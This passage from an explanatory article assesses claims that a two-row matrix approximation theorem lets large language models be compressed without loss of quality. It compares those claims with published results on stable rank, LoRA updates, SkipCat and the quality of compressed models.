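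Even a matrix with low rank by construction may be hard to compress further. An attention head compares queries with keys through the product of two weight matrices, and the rank of this product can't exceed the length of a key, which is 128 in Llama 3.1-8B. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) computed the singular values of this product for every head in five models and found a flat spectrum in all of them.

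As evidence on the other side, *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) found that weight matrices in Phi-2 (about 2.8 billion parameters) and GPT-J (about 6 billion) generally have small stable ranks. But one dominant singular value is enough to make the stable rank small, no matter how many others there are. The table shows this for four simplified spectra.

| Singular values of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Stable rank | Share of the sum of squares in the first two | Theorem's limit, 64σ₃ |
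|---|---|---|---|
| Like those of random numbers | 1,024 | 0.2% | 64σ₁ |
| 128 equal values, the rest zero | 128 | 1.6% | 64σ₁ |
| One value 10 times as large as all the others | 42 | 2.4% | 6.4σ₁ |
| One value 64 times as large as all the others | 2 | 50% | σ₁ |

*Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (Xu, 2026) gives an inequality showing that, in general, the share held by the first two singular values is at most 2 divided by the stable rank. If the stable rank is 40, their share is at most 5 percent. This Xu is Mingxue Xu of Imperial College London, not the Xu who averaged polynomials.

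A typical layer is probably closer to the first three rows of the table than to the last, so a rank-2 approximation would capture a few percent of it at most. It would also reduce every output of the layer, a list of 4,096 numbers, to a combination of the same two fixed vectors, so the layer could pass on only two numbers about each token.

### The ranks that usable models keep

Low-rank compression of a square matrix reduces the number of parameters only when the rank is below half the number of rows, which is 2,048 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. *SkipCat* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on Llama 2 7B, whose attention matrices are also this size. At a 20 percent reduction, which means rank 1,638 for such a matrix, SVD-LLM, a method that accounts for the layer's typical inputs, raised perplexity on WikiText2 from 5.47 to 8.82. At 30 percent, or rank 1,434, perplexity reached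 11.75. Both ranks are more than 700 times the rank that the theorem covers.

In *Spectral Weight Decay*, Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) tried to train models whose weights are easier to compress. Standard weight decay shrinks all the singular values of a matrix by the same percentage at each training step. Their version subtracts the same amount from each, which shrinks the small ones by a larger percentage.

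The researchers measured the result by effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of a matrix's singular values, treated as probabilities after dividing each by their sum. If r singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is r. In a model trained this way, reducing each matrix to its effective rank preserved quality, and reducing it further made the model sharply worse.

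After ordinary training, a model with 500 million parameters could shrink by a factor of only 1.14 if compression was allowed to raise its validation loss, the logarithm of perplexity, by 4 percent. Training with the low-rank method increased that factor to 1.89. Even models trained to have low rank are far from rank 2. In a comparison of training algorithms, strong settings of the method reduced the mean effective rank to about 300.

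### Fine-tuning updates

Very low rank is more plausible for the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the weight matrix unchanged and learns a correction to it, built as the product of two thin matrices. This product has a small rank chosen in advance. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) connects such methods with a theorem about simpler networks with no nonlinear functions. If such a network learns a low-rank target, many of its singular values can shrink to zero during training.

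*PHLoRA* (2025) starts from a fully fine-tuned model, subtracts the original weights, and keeps the largest singular values of the difference, usually 32 or 64 of them. At rank 32, the update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6 percent of the full size.

An update of rank 1 or 2 might be enough for some tasks. The two-column theorem would then apply, but it would be of little use. LoRA learns the thin factors directly, so nobody has to choose rows. If a finished update has rank exactly 2, σ₃ is zero, and any two rows that form an invertible block of U recover the update exactly. If the rank is only approximately 2, a singular value decomposition gives an approximation of the same size with an error of σ₃, and a computer can calculate the decomposition for a matrix this large in under a minute. The limit of 64σ₃ matters only to someone who needs actual rows of the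 update, for instance to predict the change in every output of the layer from the changes in two of them.

### "Without loss of quality"

The theorem limits the error in a matrix, but that error is only loosely connected to the quality of a model's answers, which is what the claim of no lost quality is about.

A limit on the spectral norm of the error covers every possible input, including ones the layer never receives. If the real inputs avoid the directions where the error is large, the limit overstates the error they produce. Real inputs may also lie along directions that look unimportant in the weights. According to *AA-SVD* (2026), keeping only the leading singular components often damages a model severely because it treats all input directions as equally important.

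Staats and colleagues found that removing small singular values raised perplexity, and did much more damage after fine-tuning for a task. This is a particular concern for chatbots, which are fine-tuned. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, cutting the main weight matrices to rank 50 kept about 88 percent of the sum of squares, but the networks did no better than chance. Accuracy began to recover only at ranks of 80 to 100.

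The error then passes through the rest of the network. If every later layer could double it, an error in the first of 32 layers could grow by a factor of about two billion. Real networks amplify errors far less than this, but a proof that relies only on norms cannot rule out such growth.

Perplexity also predicts some test scores poorly, as Park and Moon's results showed. Across Mingxue Xu's compressed models, its correlation with accuracy ranged from 0.77 on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, to 0.20 on BoolQ.

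Neither the theorem nor the paper supports the claim, even in PAI's weaker form of "no substantial reduction". Other methods can nearly preserve accuracy at modest compression. After Lu and colleagues compressed Llama 2 7B by 20 percent and fine-tuned it, its average accuracy on seven tests fell only from 54.8 to 54.4 percent. At 80 percent compression, it fell to 32.8 percent.

### Faster chatbots, search and training

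In theory, a rank-2 layer needs 1,024 times fewer multiplications. The speed-up would be much smaller because of fixed start-up time, and at the ranks that preserve quality it can disappear. Andriianov and colleagues measured a speed-up of 1.01 times for their ordinary 500-million-parameter model, at the same 4 percent rise in loss. With their special training, it was 1.18 times.

Both figures are for batches of 256 inputs, because the factorized models were faster than the originals only on large batches. An assistant on a phone usually serves one person at a time, so this kind of compression might not make it faster. It could still help a model fit into the phone's memory, but quantization saves more memory for the same loss of quality. Compact offline networks already exist, and the theorem does not produce new ones, so Ferra.ru's statement that the method makes them possible describes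 a goal of the field.

The claim about search and recommendation is better supported. According to the summary of Korshunov's longer article, search engines will have lower computing costs. Methods like ADACUR do use skeleton approximation to lower those costs, though with many more than two rows and columns. The theorem would apply directly only if two patterns of taste or relevance explained nearly the whole table.

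According to the summary of Korshunov's shorter article, AIRI's scientists applied the method to training AI. This claim has no visible basis. Sengupta and Pautov do no training in their paper, and their result concerns a matrix that is already complete.

### Guarantees for shrinking large models

Pautov's own claim about mathematical guarantees is closest to what the paper contains, since the theorem is a guarantee about approximation. The theorem originally came without an efficient way to find the two rows, but Sun's algorithm now provides one.

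The remaining restriction, to two columns, is much more serious. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 1,638, the best proved bound on the error is about 2,007σ₁₆₃₉. The full conjecture would lower it to 64σ₁₆₃₉, which is 31 times smaller.

Even that would not guarantee a good approximation. In a matrix whose singular values follow the random curve, σ₁₆₃₉ is still about half of σ₁, so the limit on the error would be about 31σ₁, far more than the error from replacing the matrix with zeros.

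### Where a proof for every k would help

The announcement has a better case if the selected rows serve another purpose than limiting the approximation error. *SkipCat* gives a good example. An ordinary rank-r approximation replaces the weight matrix with BA, where A has r rows and B has r columns. Lu and colleagues save more space as follows:

1. Choose r columns of A that form an invertible r × r block A₁, and call the remaining columns A₂. Split the input x into x₁ and x₂ in the same way.
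2. Rewrite BAx as BA₁(x₁ + A′x₂), where A′ = A₁⁻¹A₂.
3. Store only the products BA₁ and A′. The block A₁ no longer takes any space of its own.

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix compressed by 20 percent, this raises the maximum rank from 1,638 to about 2,264. On Llama 2 7B, the technique alone lowered perplexity from 8.82 to 6.71 at the same compression.

A poor choice of columns makes A₁ nearly singular and fills A′ with large numbers. In Lu and colleagues' tests, some results then exceeded 65,504, the largest number the 16-bit format can store. They solved this by choosing the columns with a strong rank-revealing QR factorization, a method related to local volume swaps. This made the values nearly 100 times smaller.

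This is the selection problem of the 1997 conjecture. Replacing the rows of A with orthonormal rows that span the same space doesn't change A′. The transpose of the new matrix is a matrix U with 4,096 rows and r orthonormal columns, and A′ contains the coefficients that express the remaining rows of U in terms of the chosen ones. For r = 2,264, the maximum-volume guarantee limits the norm of A′ to about 2,037, while the conjecture would limit it to 64.

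If the entries of the input are about 1 in size, x₂ has a length of about 43. The proved guarantee allows A′x₂ to reach about 87,000, which is too large for the format, while the conjecture would limit it to about 2,750. Proving the conjecture for every k would show that a safe choice of columns exists for such inputs, whatever the weights are. Developers would still need an algorithm to find that choice, and the existing algorithm already prevented overflow in Lu and colleagues' experiments.
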